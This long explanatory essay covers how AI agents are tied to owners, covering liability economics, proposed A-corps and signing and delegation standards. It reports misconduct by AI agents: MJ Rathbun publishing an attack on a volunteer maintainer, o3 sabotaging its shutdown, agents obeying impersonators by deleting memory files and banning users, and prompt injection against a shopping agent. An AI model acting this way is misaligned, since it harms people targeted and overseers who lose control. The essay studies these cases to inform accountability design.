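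The story shows convincingly that a rule requiring agents to have owners works only as well as the check that those owners are real, but it is less convincing about how hard feral agents would be to stop. Hu and Fangting mention that stablecoin issuers could freeze an agent's money and that websites and data services could refuse to deal with it. The agent would also need working software, and companies regularly retire old models and change how their services work.

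Qu and colleagues list reliable self-modification as an unsolved problem, because an agent that updates itself can break things that used to work. Without an owner, one of today's agents seems more likely to stop because something broke and nobody fixed it than to run for decades.

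## How does a known owner restrain an agent?

For now, an agent usually has an owner who pays for it and can switch it off. Outsiders who know who the owner is can try to restrain the agent through that person.

Identifying an agent's owner affects the agent only through what the owner can see and control. Identification alone doesn't change the text the model receives or the tool requests it returns.

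Suppose a baker's agent posts false reviews of the bakery across the street. Once people know whose agent it is, they have three ways to restrain it:

1. The baker supervises the agent more closely, because he may have to pay for the damage.
2. A court or the review site orders the baker to stop the agent.
3. Companies close accounts in the baker's name, such as his account with the review site or the model's provider.

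If a baker's agent might post false reviews, only his supervision can prevent the first one. He has little reason to supervise the agent if he thinks nobody will connect the reviews to him. An order to stop comes after a false review has been posted, and it helps only if he can still stop the agent. He may be unable to if the agent has copied itself to machines he doesn't control.

The review site can close an account without knowing whose it is, but an agent with a mailbox may be able to open another the same day. If the site knows the baker's name and checks new customers' identities, it can also refuse him a new account.

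Knowing who owns an agent does little to restrain it if the owner never checks what it does. Anthropic had records of its own agents' test runs but still took about three months to discover the agents' earliest break-in.

### What supervision is worth to the owner

Economists who study accidents treat liability as a price for causing harm. An owner who expects to pay it has a reason to spend money on prevention, up to the amount he expects to save.

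Suppose an agent has a 4% chance each month of causing a stranger $50,000 in harm. For $400 a month, its owner can pay someone to check its work, which lowers the chance to 1%. If he is liable for any harm the agent does, then:

expected saving = chance of being held liable × fall in the chance of harm × amount he would pay

If the owner has a 90% chance of being held liable, supervising the agent saves him an average of 0.9 × 0.03 × $50,000 = $1,350 a month, which is more than the supervision costs. At a 10% chance, the saving falls to $150, which is less than the cost, so he is better off not supervising the agent.

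| Chance of being held liable | Most he can pay | Monthly saving if he is liable for any harm | Monthly saving if he is liable only when careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $50,000 | $1,350 | $1,800 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $150 | $200 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $270 | $360 |

The last column assumes that a court would accept the supervision as reasonable care, so paying for it removes all his liability. This assumption raises the savings but doesn't change any of his decisions.

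Supervision costs $400 a month and prevents an average of $1,500 in harm over that time. The people the agent might harm would want its owner to pay for supervision in all three cases, but he has a financial reason to do so only in the first.

The third owner is easy to find but has too little to lose. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". This owner can pay something, but he would lose $10,000 whether the harm was $50,000 or $5 million. Under the first rule, he would need to have about $14,800 at stake for supervision to be worth its cost.

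Courts could raise damages to make up for a low chance of catching owners. With a 10% chance of liability, damages of $500,000 would make supervision worth $1,500 a month to an owner who could pay them, but would make no difference to an owner who had only $10,000.

An owner can also reduce his expected liability by hiding. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that people who risk liability for their agents will prefer agents that nobody can trace. In the example, if an owner who can pay in full and faces a 90% chance of liability supervises his agent, his expected cost is $850 a month, with $400 for supervision and $450 for the remaining risk. If he instead hides well enough to cut his chance of liability to 10% and doesn't supervise, his expected cost is $200 a month, plus whatever he spends on hiding. Hiding is therefore cheaper unless he has to spend more than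 $650 a month on it.

If liability becomes tougher but tracing doesn't improve, owners could therefore run their agents anonymously instead of supervising them more carefully. The calculation leaves out reputation and criminal charges, which give a large company more reason to supervise its agents but are less of a threat to an anonymous hobbyist.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, and at first nobody came forward as its owner. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, charting software that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the first of his four blog posts about the incident.

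The agent used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun to propose a change that would make matplotlib slightly faster. Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code, so Shambaugh rejected the change. He had also meant the task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it himself.

The agent replied with a link to its blog, according to Willison (2026). A new post there, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by AI. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact.

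Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post on the agent's blog, listed plans to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and record future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept proposing code to other projects.

In his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is informal, but it suggests the attack persuaded some readers. Meanwhile, the maintainers had decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

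The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. In his third post, Shambaugh treats this as a case where accountability worked. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised, and the publication admitted the error. MJ Rathbun's owner faced no such pressure, because nobody knew who the owner was.

Shambaugh's claim that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is "impossible" in practice seems too strong for this case. GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog, and any companies that supplied its models presumably had an account holder on file. A court could have ordered them to hand over what they knew. But Shambaugh would first have had to sue an unknown person, and an agent that runs an open-weights model on a home computer may leave no records with a provider.

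### What the owner said

The owner came forward anonymously several days later. Shambaugh's fourth post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes the owner at length. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and they switched it between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it did.

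Separate accounts and an isolated machine are sensible precautions for anyone who runs OpenClaw. Here they protected the owner's personal data, but they also left outsiders with little information that could identify the owner.

The owner told the agent to schedule its own work and blog about it. Most of their messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually told it to respond without asking them. The owner said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it, "you should act more professional".

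The agent's SOUL.md described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh found this the most remarkable thing about the file, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave. The agent could edit the file, and its owner didn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

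Parts of this account are open to doubt. The owner posted it on the agent's blog, which shows they controlled the blog but doesn't show who they are or what they had told the agent. They had an obvious reason to play down their part. In one passage, between two denials, they wrote that they "did tell it what to say". They probably left out a "not", but the private messages that could settle the question aren't public.

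404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent", noting that people had posed as agents on Moltbook. A pure hoax is unlikely because the GitHub records show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. But the attack appeared eight hours in, and a person could have sent the agent one instruction before then and otherwise let it run on its timer.

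Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that its owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are personal estimates, but the ranking seems right because the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its owner had wanted to cause trouble.

If the owner's account is true, they had almost stopped supervising the agent, and they left it running for six days after the attack. Until the owner contacted him, Shambaugh could only appeal to them in public. He then asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The request may have worked, but he could make it directly only because the owner had chosen to contact him.

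GitHub could have closed the account at any point without knowing the owner's name. Shambaugh asked the company not to delete it, because he wanted to preserve a public record.

The agent's owner could have required approval for each post, withdrawn the agent's GitHub token or switched off the machine. In a GitHub comment, the agent wrongly argued that an owner can do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". The owner remains anonymous, and the AI Incident Database lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

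### Who is responsible in law

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that an AI agent has no legal personhood and derives its identity from a person or organisation. A victim therefore can't collect damages from the agent and has to find someone else to sue.

Negligence law is the most likely basis for a claim against a careless owner. Under California's general rule, as the state's Legislature summarises it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. If MJ Rathbun's owner were sued under such a rule, the instruction to respond without asking and the six days of inaction would count against them. The mild SOUL.md would help them, because they could argue that nobody would have foreseen an attack from it. Later owners will find that harder to argue now that the case is well known.

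Shambaugh would also have to show that the post was unlawful. He calls it defamatory, but much of it is opinion about his motives, and American law protects opinion more strongly than false statements of fact.

Agency law covers people who act for others. Under the rules that Arbel and colleagues cite, an employer can be liable for what employees do as part of their job, for acts it authorised or later approved, and for carelessness in choosing or supervising employees. Judges developed these rules for human agents. To apply them to an AI agent, a court would have to decide what the agent's job was, and the best evidence might be a file that the agent had partly rewritten.

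Computer-misuse law is harder to use against an owner who didn't know what the agent was doing, because the main American statute generally requires intentional access without permission. An owner who orders a break-in has that intent, but one who only asks for a refund may not, even if the agent breaks into a computer system to get it. The Ninth Circuit shifted attention towards the person who uses an agent when it decided that a Comet user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, but that user was directing the agent at the time.

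California's Civil Code section 1714.46 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the bill, AB 316, in October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the law "narrow but targeted", which is closer to its legal effect than "simple but powerful guardrail", the description in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. An owner can still argue that the agent didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to a machine-written summary from AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can also point to the fault of others, so the owner, the software's developers and the model's provider may all blame each other.

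The law would stop MJ Rathbun's owner from defending themselves simply by saying "the agent did it". But it wouldn't help Shambaugh find the owner, and without knowing where the owner lives, he can't be sure a California court could hear the case.

An owner's ordinary duty to take care applies whether or not a statute mentions AI. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They may be right that nobody has written a complete set of rules, but owners are still responsible under that ordinary duty.

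### Thin and thick identity

Even with clear rules, a victim has to know whom the agent was acting for and which agent did the harm. Arbel and colleagues call the first "thin" identity, which ties each act to a person or organisation. The second is "thick" identity, which separates agents into distinct units, each of which keeps pursuing the same goals over time.

The main example is set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-weights agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-weights agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

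With thin identity, the FBI could find out who sent each agent. Arbel and colleagues consider this necessary but not enough. The person may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't check every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent.

Arbel and colleagues compare this with a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, the company would have a reason to choose and supervise its staff carefully, but the employee would face no penalty, even though he knows what he plans and can choose not to kill. They want the law to be able to penalize AI agents directly too, for example by taking money that an agent needs for its goal.

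A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna gives her no reason to behave. If both are content as long as either twin gets her way, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and the law has to punish both to deter either. So whether two agents should count as one depends on whether they share goals.

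An AI agent's identity is difficult to establish, because agents can copy themselves, work in groups and disappear within minutes. An agent's parts can also change. The agent MJ Rathbun kept its name and accounts while its owner switched the model it ran on, and its SOUL.md file may have changed too. Most people would call it the same agent throughout, but it's unclear which part a penalty should target.

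Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instruction to allow shutdown referred to "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they read that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The results fit that reading, but small changes of wording affect models in many ways, so they are weak evidence about what a model treats as itself.

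### Companies owned by people and run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work roughly like this:

1. A person sets up an A-corp and discloses that they own it. A public registry records the A-corp and the information needed to check its digital signature.
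2. The owner gives a managing agent the A-corp's secret key.
3. The manager gives other agents limited passes. One agent may look at network settings, and another may spend up to $100.
4. A bank or shop checks an agent's pass before it deals with that agent.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owner.

An act with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't escape liability by blaming one of its agents. An employer sometimes can when an employee does something outside the job. The pass wouldn't have to show the owner's name, just as a shop can accept a bank card without knowing much about the customer.

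A-corps would provide thin identity fairly directly. The argument that they would also provide thick identity is that an agent needs computing power to do anything, and the A-corp would own the funds that pay for it. A manager that shared its key with an agent with other goals could lose everything.

Suppose a manager has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of the same model has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy research taxis to the airport but not buy tickets. A-corps that shared control badly would waste their money and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect those that survive to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so a court could fine an A-corp without working out how many agents were inside it.

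They don't think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with that AI, and some businesses would prefer not to know whose agent they are serving. The law would therefore have to require agents to register and businesses to check them.

A lighter version would cover only risky areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would be easier to introduce, but it probably wouldn't have covered MJ Rathbun, which caused harm through a blog.

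### Objections to A-corps

Arbel and colleagues argue that fines can work on an AI agent even if, unlike people, it has no fear of losing money. An agent that keeps working towards a goal will tend to avoid actions that make the goal harder to reach, whether or not it feels anything.

They are right that the question is about behaviour, but questions about behaviour need experiments. Their evidence includes an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but an agent in the middle of a real task may not know about a penalty, or may think it has nothing left to lose. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident sacrificed their own runs partly because they thought they had already failed, so a fine would have had little effect on them.

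The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly to criminals. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would have registered owners and traceable acts, which criminals don't want. Their answer depends on how well owners' identities are checked, because a criminal could register an A-corp in the name of someone he had paid. The agent in Hu and Fangting's story does something similar when it hires people to pass identity checks for an invented heir.

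A-corps might also help a dangerous agent by letting it collect money legally while it behaves well and waits for a chance to do harm. The reply is that such an agent would look for resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. Arbel and colleagues add that A-corps that profit from a stable legal system would have a reason to help stop one that attacked it. Confiscation would still come too late if the first serious harm were a catastrophe.

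Critics object that successful A-corps could eventually control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, possibly to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and bar them from critical sectors. They assume that people would keep enough political power to do this after AIs had become very rich, which these critics doubt.

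Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a human owner could withdraw all the A-corp's profits or close it down, so the agents running it might gain little by protecting its money. The owner might let them spend some of it on their own goals, as a kind of salary, but would then be paying agents to pursue goals that nobody had assigned.

The most practical difficulty is limited liability. Arbel and colleagues would limit owners' losses to what they had put into the A-corp, as with an ordinary company. They argue that this would encourage people to register, and that punishing an owner for harm he couldn't have prevented deters nobody. Courts could still pursue owners who put in too little money or used the A-corp for fraud, and lawmakers could remove the limit if it proved too generous.

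But an owner who puts $10,000 into an A-corp is in the same position as the owner who has only $10,000 to lose. Even if everyone knows his name and he has a 90% chance of being held liable, supervision costs him $400 a month and saves him only $270. To make supervision worth paying for, the law would have to require him to put in nearly $15,000, or let victims claim against the rest of his money.

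## How can a service check whose agent it is dealing with?

A-corps would depend on banks and shops checking an agent's pass before dealing with it. Today a shop usually has to guess whether a person or an agent placed an order, and on whose behalf.

### What a website sees by default

Every program that requests a web page gives the website a network address to send the page to and a short text naming the program, such as "Chrome". The program can put anything in that text. Amazon accused Perplexity of using this to disguise Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser.

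An IP address is harder to fake, because the service has to send the page there. But it belongs to a connection or a machine, and everyone in an office may share the same address. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may run on several devices, move between them and act for different people. The address doesn't show which agent sent a request, whom it was acting for or what that person had allowed.

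Some websites still try to keep agents out by checking IP addresses, but the results are inconsistent. When Mira, one of the agents Shapira and colleagues studied, tried to download a research paper, the website showed it a CAPTCHA. Mira attributed this to a block on IP addresses from data centres. But Doug had downloaded the same paper earlier that day from a machine at the same hosting company, and Mira then got it through another of the website's web addresses. Both agents belonged to Andy, so the difference had nothing to do with who owned them.

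A shop can mistake an agent for its owner when the agent works in the owner's logged-in browser, and may then accept an order the owner never asked for.

### A signed request

A digital signature lets a program prove that it holds a private key without revealing the key. The program signs with the private key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for agents and other automated visitors, applies digital signatures to web requests.

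Suppose an owner tells her agent to buy a $45 kettle, and the agent runs on the servers of the company that made it. The order would go through roughly like this:

1. In advance, the company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address under its own name.
2. The agent's software prepares the order and computes a signature from selected parts of it, including the shop's address and the time.
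3. The software sends the order with the signature and a pointer to the public key.
4. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved.
5. The shop checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part, and the shop also rejects old signatures so that nobody can record an order and send it again later.
6. The shop looks up which company published the key and decides whether to accept the order.

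In symbols:

signature = Sign(private key, signed parts of the request)

Check(public key, signed parts of the request, signature) = pass or fail

Passing the check proves that someone with the company's private key signed those parts of the request recently. It doesn't identify the customer, because the company may use the same key for every customer's agent. The company would have to look in its own records to find out who wanted a kettle.

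Someone who runs OpenClaw at home would need her own private key to use this scheme. If every copy of the software came with the same key, any user could sign as any other. She could publish the matching public key on a website she controls. The shop could then link the agent to that website, but wouldn't necessarily know who owned it.

A signature would answer Amazon's objection that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it would also make Muse easier to block. Companies whose agents are unwelcome therefore have a reason not to sign their requests, and a shop can't assume that an unsigned request comes from a person.

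### Adding the owner's permission

A delegation token is a signed statement of what an owner allows an agent to do. For the kettle, it might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner | The customer's account at the shop |
| Agent | The public key that matches the agent's signatures |
| Permitted action | Buy one kettle |
| Limit | $60 |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today |

To get the token, the agent's software sends the owner to the shop's login page. She logs in, reads what the agent is asking for and approves it. The shop's login service then signs the token and gives it to the agent, which attaches it to the order. Before selling the kettle, the shop checks the login service's signature, compares the order with the limits, and confirms that the key in the token matches the one used to sign the request.

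OAuth, which lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password, works in a similar way. Its permissions usually cover something broad, such as reading a calendar. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth has no standard way to match its permissions to the things an agent can do, so the shop and the agent's developer would have to agree on what "buy one kettle" means.

The two checks catch different problems:

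| What reaches the shop | Signature | Token |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a $45 kettle | Passes | Passes |
| The agent orders a $75 kettle | Passes | Fails because the price is over the limit |
| A stranger copies the token and orders with his own software | Passes, but with the stranger's key | Fails because the keys don't match |
| A web page tricks the agent into sending a $45 kettle to a stranger | Passes | Passes |

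Many OAuth tokens don't include the agent's key, so they work for anyone who holds them. The stranger in the third row would get his kettle with such a token.

The problem in the last row is harder to fix, because the right agent placed an order within its limits, but the owner didn't want it. She could have the token allow deliveries only to her home address. At worst, a planted instruction could then make the agent order her a kettle she didn't choose. Each added limit leaves less for the model to get wrong, but she has to think of it beforehand.

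### The main proposals

The idea of giving agents identifiers is older than OpenClaw. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. The identifier would be linked to information that people dealing with the instance might need, such as whom to contact if the system malfunctions. Later proposals mostly cover one part of this scheme.

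Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts and guidelines in April 2026 and rated only one entry, WIMSE/SPIFFE, as ready for use. It gives short-lived credentials to running programs, so a company can confirm that a request came from a particular program on a particular machine. It doesn't determine what the program may do. It also doesn't establish who will pay if an order is wrong, which matters more to a shop than which program placed the order.

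Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that OAuth handles a simple grant from an owner to an agent well, so they go too far when they also claim that identity systems built for people have "collapsed" because of agents.

With decentralised identifiers, no company has to issue the identity. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that the holder creates the identifier from a public key and proves control of it with the private key. Other organisations can then issue signed statements about the holder. For instance, a bank might certify that a customer it has identified owns the agent, and a shop could check the bank's signature without contacting the bank.

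A service cannot tell who owns an agent from the identifier alone. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at almost no cost, so a banned agent could return under a new one within seconds. They also describe an agent that builds up a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. Their proposed system would record a fingerprint of the model, monitor the agent's behaviour, and link its actions to a responsible person. Monitoring might catch such a switch, but the system would have to distinguish it from an ordinary change of model, which OpenClaw owners can make at any time.

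DNSid would instead link a lasting identity for each agent to an existing domain name. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, who co-designed the protocol that connects the internet's networks, has joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, the group behind DNSid. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries and so has a commercial interest in making domain names more important. The approach is still sensible because a service can ask a domain's registrar who registered it, though the answer is only as reliable as the details the registrar collected.

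| Proposal | What a successful check would show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Which instance is acting, with linked information about it | A research proposal from 2024 |
| Web Bot Auth | Who published the key that signed the request | A draft that a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took up in 2025 |
| OAuth-based delegation | That an account holder granted a permission | Widely used for ordinary apps; extensions for agents are under discussion |
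| Decentralised identifiers | That the same key holder is acting as before | An existing web standard; Ramil and colleagues' system for agents is a research proposal |
| DNSid | Which domain name stands behind the agent | A design submitted to the IETF, which doesn't amount to its approval |
| Work by the US standards institute, NIST | Nothing yet, since it concerns how to apply existing standards | A concept paper with five focus areas and a request for comments from industry |

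NIST's work could matter a great deal because companies often follow its guidance even when no law requires it. But Otsuka and colleagues found nothing in the concept paper that a developer could implement. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched its own group on the subject in July with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Biometric Update adds that standards can specify how to authenticate an agent but not who has to do it or what happens to those who don't.

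### Which agent does the identifier identify?

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the OAuth and WIMSE working groups held a joint session, and that a separate session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do under delegated authority.

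The joint session examined an ambiguity in OAuth's client identifiers, which can refer to software or to one running instance of it. A shop that wants to block a faulty version of a shopping agent needs to identify the software. If only one customer's agent is misbehaving, the shop needs to identify the instance to avoid blocking everyone who uses the same software.

Flux, another agent in *Agents of Chaos*, saw Discord messages tagged with its own user ID and took them for the words of a second Flux, either "the same agent in two session contexts" or a copy. It began publicly posting its own source code for comparison. The confusion lasted about six minutes. The user ID was correct, but it didn't show how many instances were using the account.

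Flanagan argues that a service may not need to know who owns an agent if it only has to confirm that the agent has permission. The kettle shop needs only a valid payment and an address, but the victim of a break-in needs the owner's name.

### Stolen keys and sub-agents

Someone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures. The shop would then trace the thief's order to the key's rightful holder, just as the credentials in the Hugging Face attack pointed to strangers.

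An agent can also give its key away. If an OpenClaw agent can read the file that contains its private key, a planted instruction might get it to send the file to a stranger. The owner can prevent this by keeping the key in a chip that makes signatures but never reveals the key. An attacker who controls the agent can still use the chip to make signatures, but only until the owner regains control. Expiry times also limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token. Someone who steals the kettle token at 5 p.m. has an hour to use it.

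Many organisations have taken neither precaution and have not even given each agent its own key. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use credentials that belong to people. When ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the key which of them placed an order, and revoking it stops all ten.

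Sub-agents complicate matters further. Suppose the shopping agent starts one sub-agent to compare prices, and that sub-agent starts another to place the order. The shop receives a request from an agent the owner has never heard of. It would have to check each grant back to her, and confirm that every grant allows no more than the one before it:

permissions of the sub-agent ⊆ permissions of the agent that started it

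Otsuka and colleagues say that no deployed standard covers a chain of more than one such step. The OpenID Foundation, an industry group that develops login standards, has proposed a way for an agent to show that it is acting on a person's behalf instead of appearing to be that person. The proposal relies on asking the person for consent, which Otsuka and colleagues think is too slow for agents that work on their own. Asking would work when an owner is buying a kettle, but not when their agents start hundreds of sub-agents overnight.

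Even a perfect check of the chain would not catch sub-agents that together spend more than the agent is allowed to. If the agent gives three sub-agents a $60 limit each, none of them has more authority than the agent itself, but together they can spend $180. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total across all the branches, and if each sub-agent buys from a different shop, no shop can do that alone.

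### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

An agent has to check identities too, because a service that has correctly identified an agent can still be dealing with an impostor's instructions.

Shapira and colleagues tested this with Ash, whose owner was Chris. A researcher who wasn't the owner repeatedly asked Ash for information about other people. Ash grew suspicious, refused, and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID wasn't Chris's and refused again.

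The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It began preparing to shut down its system when told to, and deleted the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before this attempt succeeded, so an agent can make the right check in one conversation and omit it in the next.

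Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so the agent has it in every channel. That would help on Discord, but the model might still fail to compare it with the sender's ID. It would be safer for the gateway to compare the IDs and withhold privileged tools when they don't match, because that check wouldn't depend on whether a message sounds like Chris.

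After the two-week study, a researcher named Natalie used the same trick to tell Ash that a man she had invented was threatening Chris and others. Ash sent a warning to its whole mailing list, and within minutes recipients were asking her about it. The emails came from Ash's account, so a signature on them would have been valid. Anyone who traced the signature to Ash's owner would have blamed Chris for Natalie's accusation.

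The agents often complied with people who didn't claim to be their owner. For example, Natalie asked Mira and Doug to list files, run commands, transfer data and upload an image. They did most of it, although the requests served no purpose for their owner, Andy, and refused mainly when a request looked suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug refused but revealed Andy's private email address. The agents judged whether a request looked harmful, but they should also have checked whether the person had the right to make it.

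A researcher, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. Negev could still edit the document and later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. Because the instructions reached Ash through a link in its own memory, checking the sender of each message wouldn't have been enough to prevent this.

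The agents did resist cruder claims of authority. A researcher sent one of them more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands, and it replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Chris could also overrule other people. After a researcher had pressed Ash into promising to leave the server, Chris told it that the server belonged to Ash, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. But Chris said this in a Discord message, and an impostor might have been able to do the same.

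### What providers know about their customers

A model provider can learn more than a shop can about who runs an agent. It has an account, usually with a payment method, and receives the text the agent sends to the model. Some providers now also check identities.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A policy in force since 8 July covers the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, so an agent that calls Claude with an API key may fall outside it. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* says that Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of users it will check.

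Anthropic and OpenAI are stricter about access to models with advanced hacking capabilities. Biometric Update describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as programmes that verify users' identities, monitor their activity, and can revoke their access. Each company sets its own criteria for whom to trust.

These checks can fail when a government asks about something the provider hasn't recorded. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

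Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Biometric Update reasonably blames gaps in identity checks for turning a targeted order into a general shutdown, but more ID checks might not have been enough. A driver's licence can confirm a customer's name without showing her nationality, and the customer is often a company. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such rules may also cover foreign employees who reach a model indirectly, through internal tools or autonomous agents.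 Anthropic could know which company held an account and still not know whose request the company's agent was passing on.

The provider's knowledge helps a shop or a victim only if the provider shares it. The shop doesn't know which model produced the order, so it may not know which provider to ask.

### What identification reveals

Websites already track people, but Flanagan worries that identified agents would reveal much more. A person who visits several airline websites reveals that she may be travelling. Her agent might reveal that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview she is keeping from her employer.

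A detailed delegation token creates this risk even when everyone behaves legally. The kettle token protects the owner by limiting the agent to $60, but it also shows the shop that she is willing to pay $60. A shop that sets a different price for each customer could then charge her $59 for the $45 kettle. Her bank could check the limit instead, so that the shop never sees it, or the token could be designed to confirm that a price is acceptable without revealing the maximum.

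Identifiers can also link activities that people want to keep apart. If an agent uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a housing website and a recruitment agency, the three could combine their records without knowing the owner's name. Once any of them learned the name, they could connect it to all the combined records.

If every website demanded an identity check like Anthropic's before dealing with an agent, some people couldn't use agents on any of them. Anthropic's *Identity verification* lists documents the company won't accept, including digital driving licences, photocopies and temporary paper IDs. Someone who has only a temporary paper ID while waiting for a new one would fail that check.

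The most serious loss from requiring identification is anonymous speech. Flanagan mentions people who need an agent's help to use websites because of a disability. A nurse with a hand injury, for example, might use an agent to post anonymously about dangerous conditions in her hospital. If websites required identification only for agents, she would have to reveal her identity, but a colleague who could type would not.

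### Can an identity stay sealed?

Supporters of identification can reply that a service doesn't need to see the owner's name. A registry could check the owner's identity once, keep it secret, and give the agent a pseudonym. The service would see the pseudonym, and the registry would reveal the name only after someone showed that the agent had caused harm. A-corps would allow something similar.

This arrangement can work because stopping an agent rarely requires its owner's name. A website can block the pseudonym immediately, and the registry can suspend it everywhere if the agent is attacking people. The name is needed later, for compensation or prosecution. If MJ Rathbun's owner had been in such a registry, Scott Shambaugh could have asked it to suspend the agent on the first day.

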